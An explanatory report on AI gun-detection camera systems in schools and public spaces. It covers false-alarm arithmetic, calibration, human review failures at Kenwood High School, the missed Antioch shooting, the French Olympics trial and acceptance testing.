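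The complaint's figure is still fairly accurate for threats. If a false alarm is any alarm with no threat present, the stage pistol counts as one too, however well the network did. The share of alerts involving a real threat was probably even lower than the share that led to a police notification, because a notification doesn't prove there was a gun. At Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, the school moved students because of an alert and police found no threat, according to a news report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

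A district planning its staffing should count alerts the way the complaint does, since a replica gun takes as long to check as a telephone mistaken for a gun. An engineer trying to improve the detector needs to know which alerts came from misread objects. Districts could meet both needs by sorting every alert into one of four groups: misread object, replica, authorised gun (such as a police officer's) and unauthorised gun. The students' lawyers recommend in *Omnilert*, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, that districts publish errors and outcomes. Sorting the published figures this way would have prevented most of the confusion over the 99% figure.

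A detector can be good even if most of its alarms are false. In the example, 99.1% of alarms before review are false, even though the detector errs on only one scene in a million. Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let p be the probability that a particular scene contains a threat, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F, because it does harm only if there is no threat. Staying silent has an expected cost of pC_M. Raising the alarm is the cheaper choice when pC_M is greater than (1 − p)C_F, which means when

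p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a threat is above 1%. Most of its alarms may then be false even though the threshold is set correctly.

C_M is the harm that an alarm would have prevented, averaged over all visible guns. This is less than the full cost of a shooting, because many guns that students bring to school are never fired, and when one is, the alarm may come too late to help. A district that uses the cost of a massacre for C_M will set its threshold much too low.

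The cost of a false alarm depends on who receives it, so each stage needs its own cut-off. Suppose C_M is $1 million. If it costs $1 for a reviewer to look at a picture, an alarm is worth sending to the reviewer when the probability that it is real is above one in a million. If an unnecessary armed response costs the equivalent of $10,000, calling the police is worthwhile only when that probability is above about 1%. In the worked example, 0.9% of alarms are real on average before review, so they are well worth a reviewer's time but don't quite justify calling the police. After review, 17.5% are real, which easily justifies a call. The $1 figure should be somewhat higher, because some false alarms get past the later checks, as one did at Kenwood High School.

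In baggage screening, a three-minute search of a marked bag is worthwhile even when very few marked bags contain a gun. With one gun per 135,000 passengers, a detector that catches 90% of guns and wrongly marks 5% of bags is right about only one marked bag in 7,500.

The rule applies to each alarm separately, and averages can hide alarms that aren't worth raising. This table shows invented results for the same district over 240 days, during which ten guns are visible. The third row matches the worked example.

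| Alarm threshold | Guns detected | False alarms | False alarms per gun detected | Extra false alarms per extra gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 100 | 17 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 400 | 50 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 1,008 | 112 | 608 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6,000 | 600 | 4,992 |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the district should accept up to 1,000 extra false alarms for each extra gun detected. By that rule, 0.6 is the best of these thresholds. A threshold of 0.5 adds almost 5,000 false alarms to detect the tenth gun, which is too many even though the average is only 600 per gun.

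Assigning a number to these harms is the weakest part of the method. The people who choose the threshold also don't face the police themselves. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argues that technology that triggers police responses can add to the excessive discipline and wrongful targeting that Black and Brown children already face. If so, C_F is higher for some students than for others, even when the detector flags everyone equally often. According to The Banner, the inspector general found that Omnilert "did not show any bias" in the alert about the crisps, and that the software looks at moving objects without considering race. But a detector that ignores race can still make more errors with some groups, for example if dark objects are harder to make out against dark skin. Settling this would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups, which a district could do from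 its own alert records.

### Why confidence scores need calibration

The cost rule needs a probability, and a raw confidence score usually isn't one. According to the lawsuit, the software gave the bag of crisps a 90% probability of being a gun. One such error is weak evidence that the scores are miscalibrated, since even a calibrated detector is wrong on about 10% of the objects it scores at 0.9. But if most of the forwarded alerts had similar scores, and fewer than 1% needed the police, the scores can't have been probabilities of a real threat.

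In the worked example, hardly any evidence would be strong enough to justify a true 90% probability that a scene contains a gun. Only one scene in 101 million does, so a score would have to be about 900 million times as common in scenes with a gun as in scenes without one.

To calibrate a detector, testers run it on labelled images that it didn't train on, group the detections by score and count how many in each group are correct. If 30% of the detections scored around 0.8 are correct, the system should treat a score of 0.8 as a 30% chance of being correct. Testers usually fit a smooth curve (often by Platt scaling) or a rising staircase (often by isotonic regression) through these points so that every score has a matching probability. Calibration tells the operator how likely a detection is to be correct, but it doesn't make the detector any better at telling guns from telephones.

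The calibration has to use the site's base rate. Suppose that half the test images contain a gun, and that detections scored at 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. At a site where one scene in 1,000 contains a gun, the odds that a detection with that score is correct fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. This correction assumes that the threat-free test images resemble those from the site. Often they don't, because testers deliberately include confusing objects such as telephones and wallets, while most scenes in a corridor contain nothing like a gun. The corrected probability is then too low.

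Real guns appear too rarely to be used for calibrating the detector's scores. In the example, even a district with 7,000 cameras would see only about 15 a year. Testers can instead use ordinary footage from the site to measure how often scenes without a threat reach each score, and staged footage to measure how often scenes with a gun do. For the staged footage, people carry replicas past the same cameras, outside school hours and with the police informed. Bayes' theorem combines these two rates with an assumed base rate to estimate how likely an alert at each threshold is to be real. Because the estimate depends on the assumed base rate, it is better to give it as a range. Testers need to repeat the measurements after any model update or camera change, because either can alter the scores.

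### Tuning each camera

Using one score threshold for a whole district is convenient but wasteful. A workshop camera records drills and glue guns all day, which a detector can mistake for weapons, while a camera in an empty stairwell records almost nothing. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of a threat in the workshop. The district should sound the alarm at the same probability of a real threat in both places, unless false alarms or missed threats do more harm in one of them, and set each camera's score threshold to match that probability.

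A few cameras often produce most of the false alarms. If 70 of the 7,000 cameras produce half of them, fixing those 70 would nearly double the share of alarms that are real. It is best to fix the cause first, for instance by moving a camera away from a reflective door, masking a poster that shows a gun or adding pictures of the workshop's tools to the training data. Raising the threshold should come last, because it also makes the camera miss more guns. This is especially risky at a main entrance, which may produce many false alarms simply because everyone, including anyone bringing a gun, walks through it.

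Most cameras will give too few alarms to be tuned individually. If the rate is one false alarm in 1,667 days, a camera with none in its first year may be no better than its neighbours. Grouping cameras that cover similar places, such as entrances, corridors or car parks, gives more reliable numbers. After every change, somebody should walk past the camera with a replica gun again to check that it still detects guns.

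### Requiring several frames

Requiring a detection to appear in several frames in a row reduces false alarms, but errors in different frames are not independent. An umbrella that looks like a gun in one frame will often look like one in the next. Suppose a detector makes a false detection in one frame out of 1,000. If a tenth of these last for three frames, requiring three in a row cuts the rate to one in 10,000. That tenfold reduction is well worth having, though it is much smaller than if errors were independent, when the rate would fall to one in a billion.

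Confirmation also makes the detector miss more. If it finds a visible gun in 80% of frames, and its misses are independent, it will find the gun in all three of three frames only 51% of the time. Requiring two of three raises this to 90%, and three of five to 94%. Misses aren't fully independent either, since a hand that covers the gun in one frame probably covers it in the next, so testers should measure the real rates on staged video, including clips in which the gun is visible for less than a second.

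The time needed for confirmation also depends on the frame rate. Five frames take half a second at ten frames a second, but five seconds at one frame a second. False alarms per camera per day, measured after confirmation, are a much better basis for comparing products than a rate per frame, because a single umbrella can produce hundreds of false detections in a minute.

### Setting an alarm budget

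An alarm budget is the largest number of alarms the people at each stage can check properly. A district can work it out from the staff on duty, the time each check takes and the staff's other work. The district should base the budget on the busiest hour rather than the daily average, because false alarms come in bursts, for instance when hundreds of students arrive with umbrellas on a rainy day.

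Each stage of review needs its own limit on alerts. The 68 flagged objects a day estimated for Baltimore County are fewer than seven an hour over a ten-hour day, which one trained reviewer could handle. Three forwarded alerts a day also seem manageable for the district's central staff. Attention may be a harder limit than workload, because someone who has received hundreds of alerts, nearly all of them harmless, will find it difficult to treat the next one as a possible shooting. Sending alerts to fewer people reduces this problem without making the detector miss more threats.

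To apply the budget, the district runs the detector on a few weeks of ordinary footage and finds the lowest threshold that keeps the number of alarms within budget. It then uses staged footage to measure the detection rate at that threshold. If the cost rule gives a higher threshold, the district should use that one, because the extra alarms would do more harm than good even if staff had time to review them. If the cost rule gives a lower threshold, keeping to the budget means missing guns that would be worth detecting, and the district needs more reviewers, better-placed cameras or a better detector. Sometimes no threshold gives both a tolerable number of alarms and a useful detection rate. Finding this out in a trial costs much less than finding it out after signing a three-year contract.

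## Checking an alarm before anyone acts on it

Most alarms are false when threats are rare, so somebody has to check each one before police or guards respond. Suppliers and buyers often present this check, usually called keeping a human in the loop, as the safeguard against a detector's mistakes. On 20 October 2025, staff cancelled a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County within two minutes, but police still arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed a student.

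### The steps between alarm and response

The first reviewer sees a frame or short clip with a box around the suspected weapon and decides whether to forward it. This person often works for the supplier, far from the site. The reviewer may make the same mistake as the detector, and won't know, for example, that the drama club is rehearsing with a stage pistol.

A local decision-maker then judges whether the threat is real. They know the site and may be able to check other cameras or phone someone in the building. But they may be off duty, or assume that the first reviewer has already confirmed there is a gun.

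If the people checking an alarm see no threat, they cancel it. The cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alarm before any of them acts on it. It is easy to miss, because a picture of a possible gunman attracts far more attention than a later text message.

If the threat looks real, somebody calls the police or sends guards. Details can get lost each time someone relays the message, so "the software flagged a possible gun" may reach the officers as "a person with a gun".

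Finally, somebody should record what the detector flagged, who decided what and when, and what the responders found. The alarm software can log its own messages, but not phone calls or forwarded screenshots.

### What happened at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a lift home after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools gives this timeline:

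| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's executive director of school safety, its safety manager and a facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours are over, so he or she calls the local precinct. |
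| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had put the empty bag in his pocket by the time the police came. He said they pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the bag.

The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. The police department had taken part in the decision to cancel through its facilitator, yet its officers responded as if the threat were still active. The delay would also have been dangerous if the gun had been real, since the police arrived 19 minutes after the alert. If the reviewers had called them at 7:06 and the journey had taken the same six minutes, they would have arrived by about 7:12.

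### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general's report of November 2025 examined the Kenwood alert and, according to The Banner, found that the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand had set off the detector. He was holding an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the item's reflective properties contributed. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring on the bag and the way Allen held it.

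The inspector general wrote that the system had not detected a crisp bag as a threat, but the detector still raised a false alarm about a harmless object. The inspector general's finding suggests that adding photographs of crisp bags to the training data would do little good. Clips of people holding various small objects at hip height would probably help more, including some filmed after dark, since the sun had set about 40 minutes before the alert.

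The phone interface contributed to the mistake that followed. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed its link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation message only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

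This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's call, so the message had probably been on her phone for some time. A cancellation notice on the picture itself would have been much harder to miss.

The investigators also found procedural weaknesses. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the investigators found the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The district said it had trained administrators in person before turning the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove it.

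The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all its administrators that month.

### The lawsuit and the responses to it

Allen and his three friends sued on 17 November 2026. Their complaint alleges much more than the inspector general found, and no court has ruled on it.

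Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026) summarises the 31-page complaint, which alleges that the principal never acknowledged the cancellation or checked whether the alert was still active. It also alleges that she sent a screenshot of Allen to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. Six police cars then surrounded the students. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports the allegation that eight officers got out, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four students. The complaint puts the police arrival at 7:21, two minutes earlier than the district does. It also alleges that the principal later texted colleagues a message making light of the incident, with four laughing emojis.

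The students' lawyers say Omnilert's staff, the principal and the police missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). The students want damages and a court order stopping the district and police from using Omnilert until they have adequate verification and training.

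The Baltimore County school district had a procedure for checking alerts from its AI weapons detection system. Its safety department reviewed the alerts, and only that department called the police about them. The complaint's claim that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", quoted by Griffith (2026) in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, therefore seems too strong. But the procedure can't have been very clear, because the district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators were expected to work directly with central security staff.

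Omnilert said in 2025 that its system had worked as intended. Its monitoring team had looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the district within seconds for a decision. A spokesperson said most people would still think it looked like a gun. Allen, whom police had shown the picture, said it looked like a bag of crisps. GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the district also said the technology had worked as intended, and that its superintendent defended using it. The police said their officers had responded appropriately and proportionally to the information they had. Omnilert, the district and the police all declined to comment on the lawsuit.

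The description "worked as intended" is defensible if the software's only job is to pick out images for people to check. But Omnilert also sells the first human review of those images, and its reviewers forwarded a picture that the district's staff rejected within two minutes.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

People often accept a computer's advice even when they have the evidence to reject it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students in a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it 65% of the time.

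Experts reading images make similar errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience gave only partial protection.

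An alarm reviewer is in a similar position, since the software has already drawn a box around the supposed gun. The box may have influenced Omnilert's reviewers at Kenwood, although nobody has tested that, and it didn't mislead the three people who cancelled the alert.

Frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and most volunteers responded to about that percentage of them. If reviewers did the same with alarms that are almost never real, they would ignore nearly all of them.

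How often someone sees alarms could therefore affect which error they make. A supplier's reviewer may see dozens of flagged pictures a day and become too ready to dismiss them, while a principal who rarely gets an alert is more likely to accept it without question. If Baltimore County's staff received 2,000 alerts in two years, spread evenly over 165 schools, each school had about one every two months.

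### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers also miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where volunteers looked for tools among other objects in simulated baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to expect none and stopped searching too soon.

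Professional screeners show the same effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport officers on simulated X-ray images of bags. The officers detected threats better when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. After the set with many threats, they also did better on a final set with few than they had on the earlier sets with few. Practice may explain some of that gain, but the result suggests that a short session with many threats and immediate feedback can help officers detect rare threats afterwards.

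Researchers don't fully agree on why people miss targets more often when they are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many misses came from pressing "no" too quickly. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same option in a harder task, searching simulated baggage, they still missed many rare targets. An "undo" button is worth having, but it won't prevent all of these misses.

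Unlike the participants in these experiments, a reviewer looking at a marked object doesn't have to search the whole picture, so giving up early should matter less. Reluctance to say "yes" could still matter a great deal. In the worked example of a district with 7,000 cameras, 0.9% of alarms are real before review, which is close to the rarest condition in the 2005 experiment. The example assumes that reviewers dismiss 5% of real alarms. If they dismissed 30%, they would reject nearly three of every nine guns the detector found.

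Airport research also suggests that a human check can make detection worse. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of using automatic explosives detection with screeners at two international airports. Either the screener could clear the machine's alarm after looking at the image, or the alarm was final. More explosives were detected when the alarm was final, but there were slightly more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting when an alarm leads to a bag search, but they would do far more harm if every alarm sent armed police to a school.

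### Is a human in the loop enough?

The Kenwood case is strong evidence against relying on human review alone. The people with the authority to cancel the alarm did so quickly and correctly, but nothing required the others who had received the alarm to follow their decision. Councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad outcomes have "multiple failure points". In this case, the software, Omnilert's reviewers, the principal and the police call each added to the problem or failed to stop it.

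Adding more people can make errors more likely. If 15 people receive every alert, any of them can start a police response, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly acting on a cancelled alert, there is a 14% chance that at least one will. Requiring several people to agree before calling the police can instead cause more real alarms to be missed. If two reviewers check alarms in sequence and each independently dismisses 5% of the real ones they see, together they miss almost 10%. If each dismisses 30%, they miss 51%.

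Human review of alarms also can't catch a gun that the detector never flags, which is the failure alleged in the lawsuit over the Antioch shooting. Review mainly helps reduce false alarms, and only if the reviewers can see the evidence clearly and their decision controls what happens next.

### Procedures for handling alarms

A cancellation should reach everyone who got the alert, through the same channel, and change the alert itself. Anyone who opens the picture afterwards should first see "cancelled" across it, and the word should stay visible when they zoom in. Screenshots don't update, so the software should also print the time, an alert number and "check status before acting" on every image. A police dispatcher could then ask for the number and look it up.

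One named person on each shift should decide whether to call the police about an alert, with a deputy in case they can't be reached. Everyone else should contact that person. This rule must cover only camera alerts, because anyone who sees a gun in person should call the police immediately.

Charles County, also in Maryland, comes close to this arrangement by sending Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that the district had seen no false positives. But he also described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, and those alerts count as false alarms. His team seems to have kept them from becoming police incidents, which matters more. Baltimore County is much larger, as its spokesperson pointed out. It would need more reviewers, but it could still limit who receives alerts.

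The caller should tell the police what is known and how it is known. For example, the caller could say, "Camera software flagged a possible handgun outside the main entrance at 7:04. Our reviewer thinks it may be real. Nobody on site has reported seeing a gun." The officers at Kenwood were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which didn't mention the software or any doubt about the weapon. The caller shouldn't quote the detector's confidence score, since officers would probably read a score of 90% as a 90% chance that there is a gun.

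Drills should include cancelled alerts as well as real ones. The safety office can send a test alert, cancel it two minutes later and measure how long each recipient takes to notice the cancellation. Some drills should take place in the evening, because the Kenwood alert came after hours, when the resource officer had to pass it to the precinct. Retraining is worthwhile but weaker than fixing the interface or shortening the list of recipients, because it relies on people remembering the rule under stress.

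Reviewers need practice with realistic threats too. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images and tells the screener afterwards. A camera system could do the same with staged clips, as long as the software stops reviewers from forwarding them. Four clips a day over 200 school days would give 800 tests, enough to measure a 5% dismissal rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Reviewers could also start each shift with a short session in which half the clips show a gun and they get immediate feedback, as in the method that seemed to help the airport officers.

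## Testing for the threats a detector misses

Reviewers can record the false alarms they receive, but a missed gun produces no alert, image or log entry. A system that misses half of all guns therefore looks the same as one that misses none, until someone is shot or a gun is found some other way. The only practical way to measure the miss rate is to stage tests with replica weapons.

Ordinary records help a little. When a tip or a search turns up a gun, staff can review the video to see whether the gun was ever in view and whether the software flagged it. This is worth doing every time, but few schools find enough guns to calculate a miss rate, and the method leaves out guns that nobody found.

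### The shooting at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded two other students and then killed himself. Some of the school's cameras ran Omnilert's gun detection software, which raised no alarm before the shooting. The district had bought the software under a 2023 contract worth about $1 million, according to NDTV.

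The district and Omnilert explain this differently. The district's spokesperson said the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", as quoted in WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Omnilert blames the choice of cameras. In a statement printed in full in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, it says the district put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, which pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert also believes the gunman kept the gun hidden until he started shooting.

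The remedy depends on why the software missed the gun. If the gun was in view but too far away, the school needed a closer camera or a narrower lens. If it was outside the picture, the school needed the software on more cameras. If the gunman hid it until the first shot, no camera software could have given any warning, although a search or a metal detector at the door might have found it.

Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later raised alerts about police officers' guns. Those alerts are good evidence that the software was running, but they don't show how far away it could detect a student's handgun. Walking around the cafeteria with a replica when the system was installed would have revealed the blind area and the distance limit.

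Antonyous Henin, one of the wounded students, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. His complaint alleges that the product was defective, that Omnilert misled buyers with phrases such as "unparalleled reliability", and that it removed those phrases from its website after the shooting. It also accuses System Integrations of negligence in installing, configuring, testing and maintaining the system. Omnilert denies that the software malfunctioned. The case was still pending that September, when Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) discussed it.

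The complaint also alleges that Omnilert failed to warn schools about limits it knew or should have known about, including camera placement, lighting and distance. Security Business calls this potentially the most consequential claim, because it could succeed even if the software worked as designed. A buyer should ask for these limits in writing for each camera before signing a contract.

The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras. It has also installed walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv, in all its middle and high schools. The scanners can detect metal under clothing.

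### How many pixels a gun covers

Distance is the easiest cause of misses to check in advance, because it takes only one sum:

pixels across the gun = length of the gun / width of the view × width of the image in pixels

The width of the view is measured at the gun's distance from the camera. In the earlier example, a 20-centimetre handgun seen from the side in a view 20 metres wide spans 0.2 / 20 × 1,920, or about 19 pixels. In a view 60 metres wide, it spans about six. A lens with a 90-degree field of view covers those widths at 10 and 30 metres from the camera.

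| Width of view | Pixels per metre | Gun in the original image | Gun in a copy 640 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 m | 300 | 60 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 20 m | 96 | 19 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 60 m | 32 | 6 pixels | 2 pixels |

Tripling the distance cuts the gun's area in the image to a ninth. The table's figures are also for a gun seen from the best angle. A pistol pointing at the camera may be only three centimetres wide, or three pixels in the 20-metre view.

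A sharper camera may not help if the software still shrinks each frame to 640 pixels. A 4K camera, with an image 3,840 pixels wide, would then double the numbers in the third column but leave the last column unchanged. Some software instead cuts the frame into tiles and runs the detector on each one at full resolution. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs at least six tiles of 640 by 640, so this takes about six times as much computing. Buyers of better cameras should ask what image size the detector receives.

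Installers may also be working to a pixel density meant for a different task. The 2014 guidelines of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, call for 25 pixels per metre for an operator to detect a person and 250 to identify a stranger. At 25 pixels per metre, a handgun is five pixels long, so a camera that meets the guideline for detecting people can be useless for detecting guns.

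### Other causes of misses

Much of the best public evidence on the other causes comes from France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance, which began around the 2024 Olympics. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) is the official evaluation. Most of it concerns Wintics software used by the Paris police and the transport operators SNCF and RATP. Cannes tested software from another company, Videtics, and was the only user to try gun detection. Wintics had decided that its software wasn't good enough at detecting guns.

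At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, the software failed to detect some of the guns police officers were carrying, especially those close against the body. The camera may then capture only part of the weapon, with little contrast against the clothing behind it. The software did much better in tests later that year, when it detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol. The committee attributes the improvement partly to lower cameras and partly to better configuration. Operators often mount cameras high to protect them from damage and theft, but this makes people smaller in the image and shows them from a steeper angle.

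The Paris police also found the software much less effective at night, even though it was designed to work with infrared. Operators had configured the system in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Games affected detection so badly that they temporarily switched off some cameras. A buyer's records should include any periods when cameras are off, because the system misses everything those cameras would have shown.

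Clutter can hide a target completely or make it blend into the background. In dense crowds, the software missed some people standing in a forbidden zone. It also missed some bag owners because they were sitting down, were partly behind their luggage or wore clothes close in colour to the floor or wall. Missing an owner caused a false alarm about an abandoned bag, but the same error at a fence would let an intruder go undetected.

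Some causes of missed threats lie outside the neural network. If someone knocks a camera, the zone drawn on its picture may no longer cover the right area. A camera connected by 4G may send too few frames a second for the detector to work properly. A test on high-quality recorded clips won't reveal either problem.

Finally, a detector tends to do worse on images unlike those in its training data. The committee found that results in stations and streets differed from those in the laboratory tests held before the contracts were awarded. It cites differences in camera position, the size of people in the image, weather, lighting, crowds and local equipment. Sites also change after the software has been configured. At the Gare du Nord in Paris, extra furniture and puddles caused false alarms during the Games. Similar changes can also cause misses, which produce no alert. For instance, a new display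 stand might block half the camera's view.

### Does a detector miss some people more than others?

Researchers have found that detectors that look for people make more errors on some groups than on others. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern reported that standard detectors were less accurate at finding pedestrians with darker skin in street scenes, and that neither the time of day nor obstructed views explained the difference. Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024) and found the clearest difference between age groups. The proportion of children missed was about 20% higher than the proportion of adults missed. Children's smaller size probably explains some of this difference.

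Both studies used images for self-driving cars, so the numbers don't transfer directly to security cameras. The age gap is still a concern for railways and building sites, where a child may be the intruder most in need of help. The French committee also reports that the software sometimes labelled people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, as abandoned objects. An overall accuracy figure would not show this error.

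These findings don't establish whether a weapon detector's miss rate depends on who is carrying the weapon. A buyer can test this by having people with different skin tones, heights and clothing carry the same replica along the same route. Small tests will reveal only large differences. A tester needs about 435 trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 10%. Few schools could run that many alone, so a state agency or a group of districts would be well suited to do it.

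### What the French trial measured

The French trial produced thousands of alerts but very little information about misses. These are some of the results from the Olympics:

| Operator and type of alert | Alerts | False | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, entry into a forbidden zone | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
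| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |

Many alerts were correct but useless. Of the 102 objects that SNCF's system correctly identified as unattended, 81 were cleaning equipment. The Games also had so many police and staff on site that they often already knew about a problem.

To measure misses, the operators would have had to watch the video themselves and compare it with the alerts. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for this check on a sample, but only some operators did it, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or entering a forbidden zone. SNCF looked through its incident reports for events the software should have detected and found none, but this method can only find missed events that somebody else noticed and reported.

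At one Paralympic site, Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols entering a forbidden zone. Until the committee asked, nobody had checked whether it had missed any others. There had been only two patrols, so it had missed none. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two detections out of two are statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%.

The operators could also learn little from a lack of alerts. RATP set the speed that counted as a crowd surge so high that it received no surge alerts during the Olympics. When overcrowding caused difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF found that none of the cameras configured to detect overcrowding were pointed where they could have detected it. Omnilert describes the same kind of failure at Antioch.

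In Cannes, the problem was too many alarms. The software raised 37,194 during the 13-day festival, from only 17 cameras. One officer was on duty at a time and would have had to handle about two alarms a minute, day and night, to keep up. The officers handled 25,639, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. More than 11,000 went unhandled, and a real threat among them would have been missed even though the software had detected it.

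The city later raised the alarm threshold to reduce the workload. The software still detected the soldiers' rifles, but the evaluation doesn't give the number of armed soldiers who passed the cameras without an alert, so readers can't calculate a miss rate. Across all the Cannes events, only one alert led officers to check in person, and they found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a funfair.

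The committee concludes that a high camera used to detect abandoned objects makes many errors, and the evidence supports this well. It also concludes that a low camera in good light gives excellent results for detecting people in a forbidden zone. This is plausible, but the operators collected too little evidence about misses to establish it. A summary published by the Sénat describes the results of the whole trial as too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the technology permanently or abandoning it.

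### Evolv and the cost of fewer misses

Misses and false alarms trade off against each other, so neither rate means much alone. Evolv's experience in American schools illustrates this, although its Express product is a walk-through scanner rather than a camera system. The scanners detect only metallic things, according to a government complaint quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, so the pixel sums and lighting problems above don't apply.

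The US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. According to its complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people screened set off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to search 500 of them every morning.

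Evolv settled the case in November 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, the BBC reported, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The proposed order prohibits the company from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, false-alarm rates or test results, and it lets certain schools cancel their contracts.

Camera buyers should therefore insist that the supplier measure misses and false alarms at the same settings. Otherwise, a company could quote its miss rate at high sensitivity and its false-alarm rate at low sensitivity. Buyers should also make the contract conditional on the system passing an acceptance test. The FTC says that Evolv's contracts generally tied schools in for several years, which left them in a weak position once they discovered problems.

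### Designing an acceptance test

An acceptance test should use the buyer's own cameras, network and alarm software, running live. Before it starts, the buyer and supplier should agree in writing on the weapons the system must detect, the areas it must cover, the time it has to raise an alarm, and the highest acceptable miss and false-alarm rates. The supplier then keeps the software version, alarm threshold and number of frames needed for confirmation unchanged until the test is over.

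For the staged threats, testers inform the police in advance, then carry several kinds of replica gun through the places the system is meant to protect. The trials should include different distances, different carriers, bright sun, rain, darkness, and corridors that are empty or crowded between lessons. Replicas may be easier or harder to detect than real guns, so police officers should ideally repeat some of the trials with their own unloaded weapons.

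Other trials should use harmless objects that look like threats, such as telephones, umbrellas, drills and, after Kenwood, small shiny objects held at hip height. In Cannes, bag straps, pushchairs and people stretching out an arm or scratching their nose caused false alarms. These trials help identify what triggers false alarms, but testers still need ordinary footage to measure the everyday false-alarm rate.

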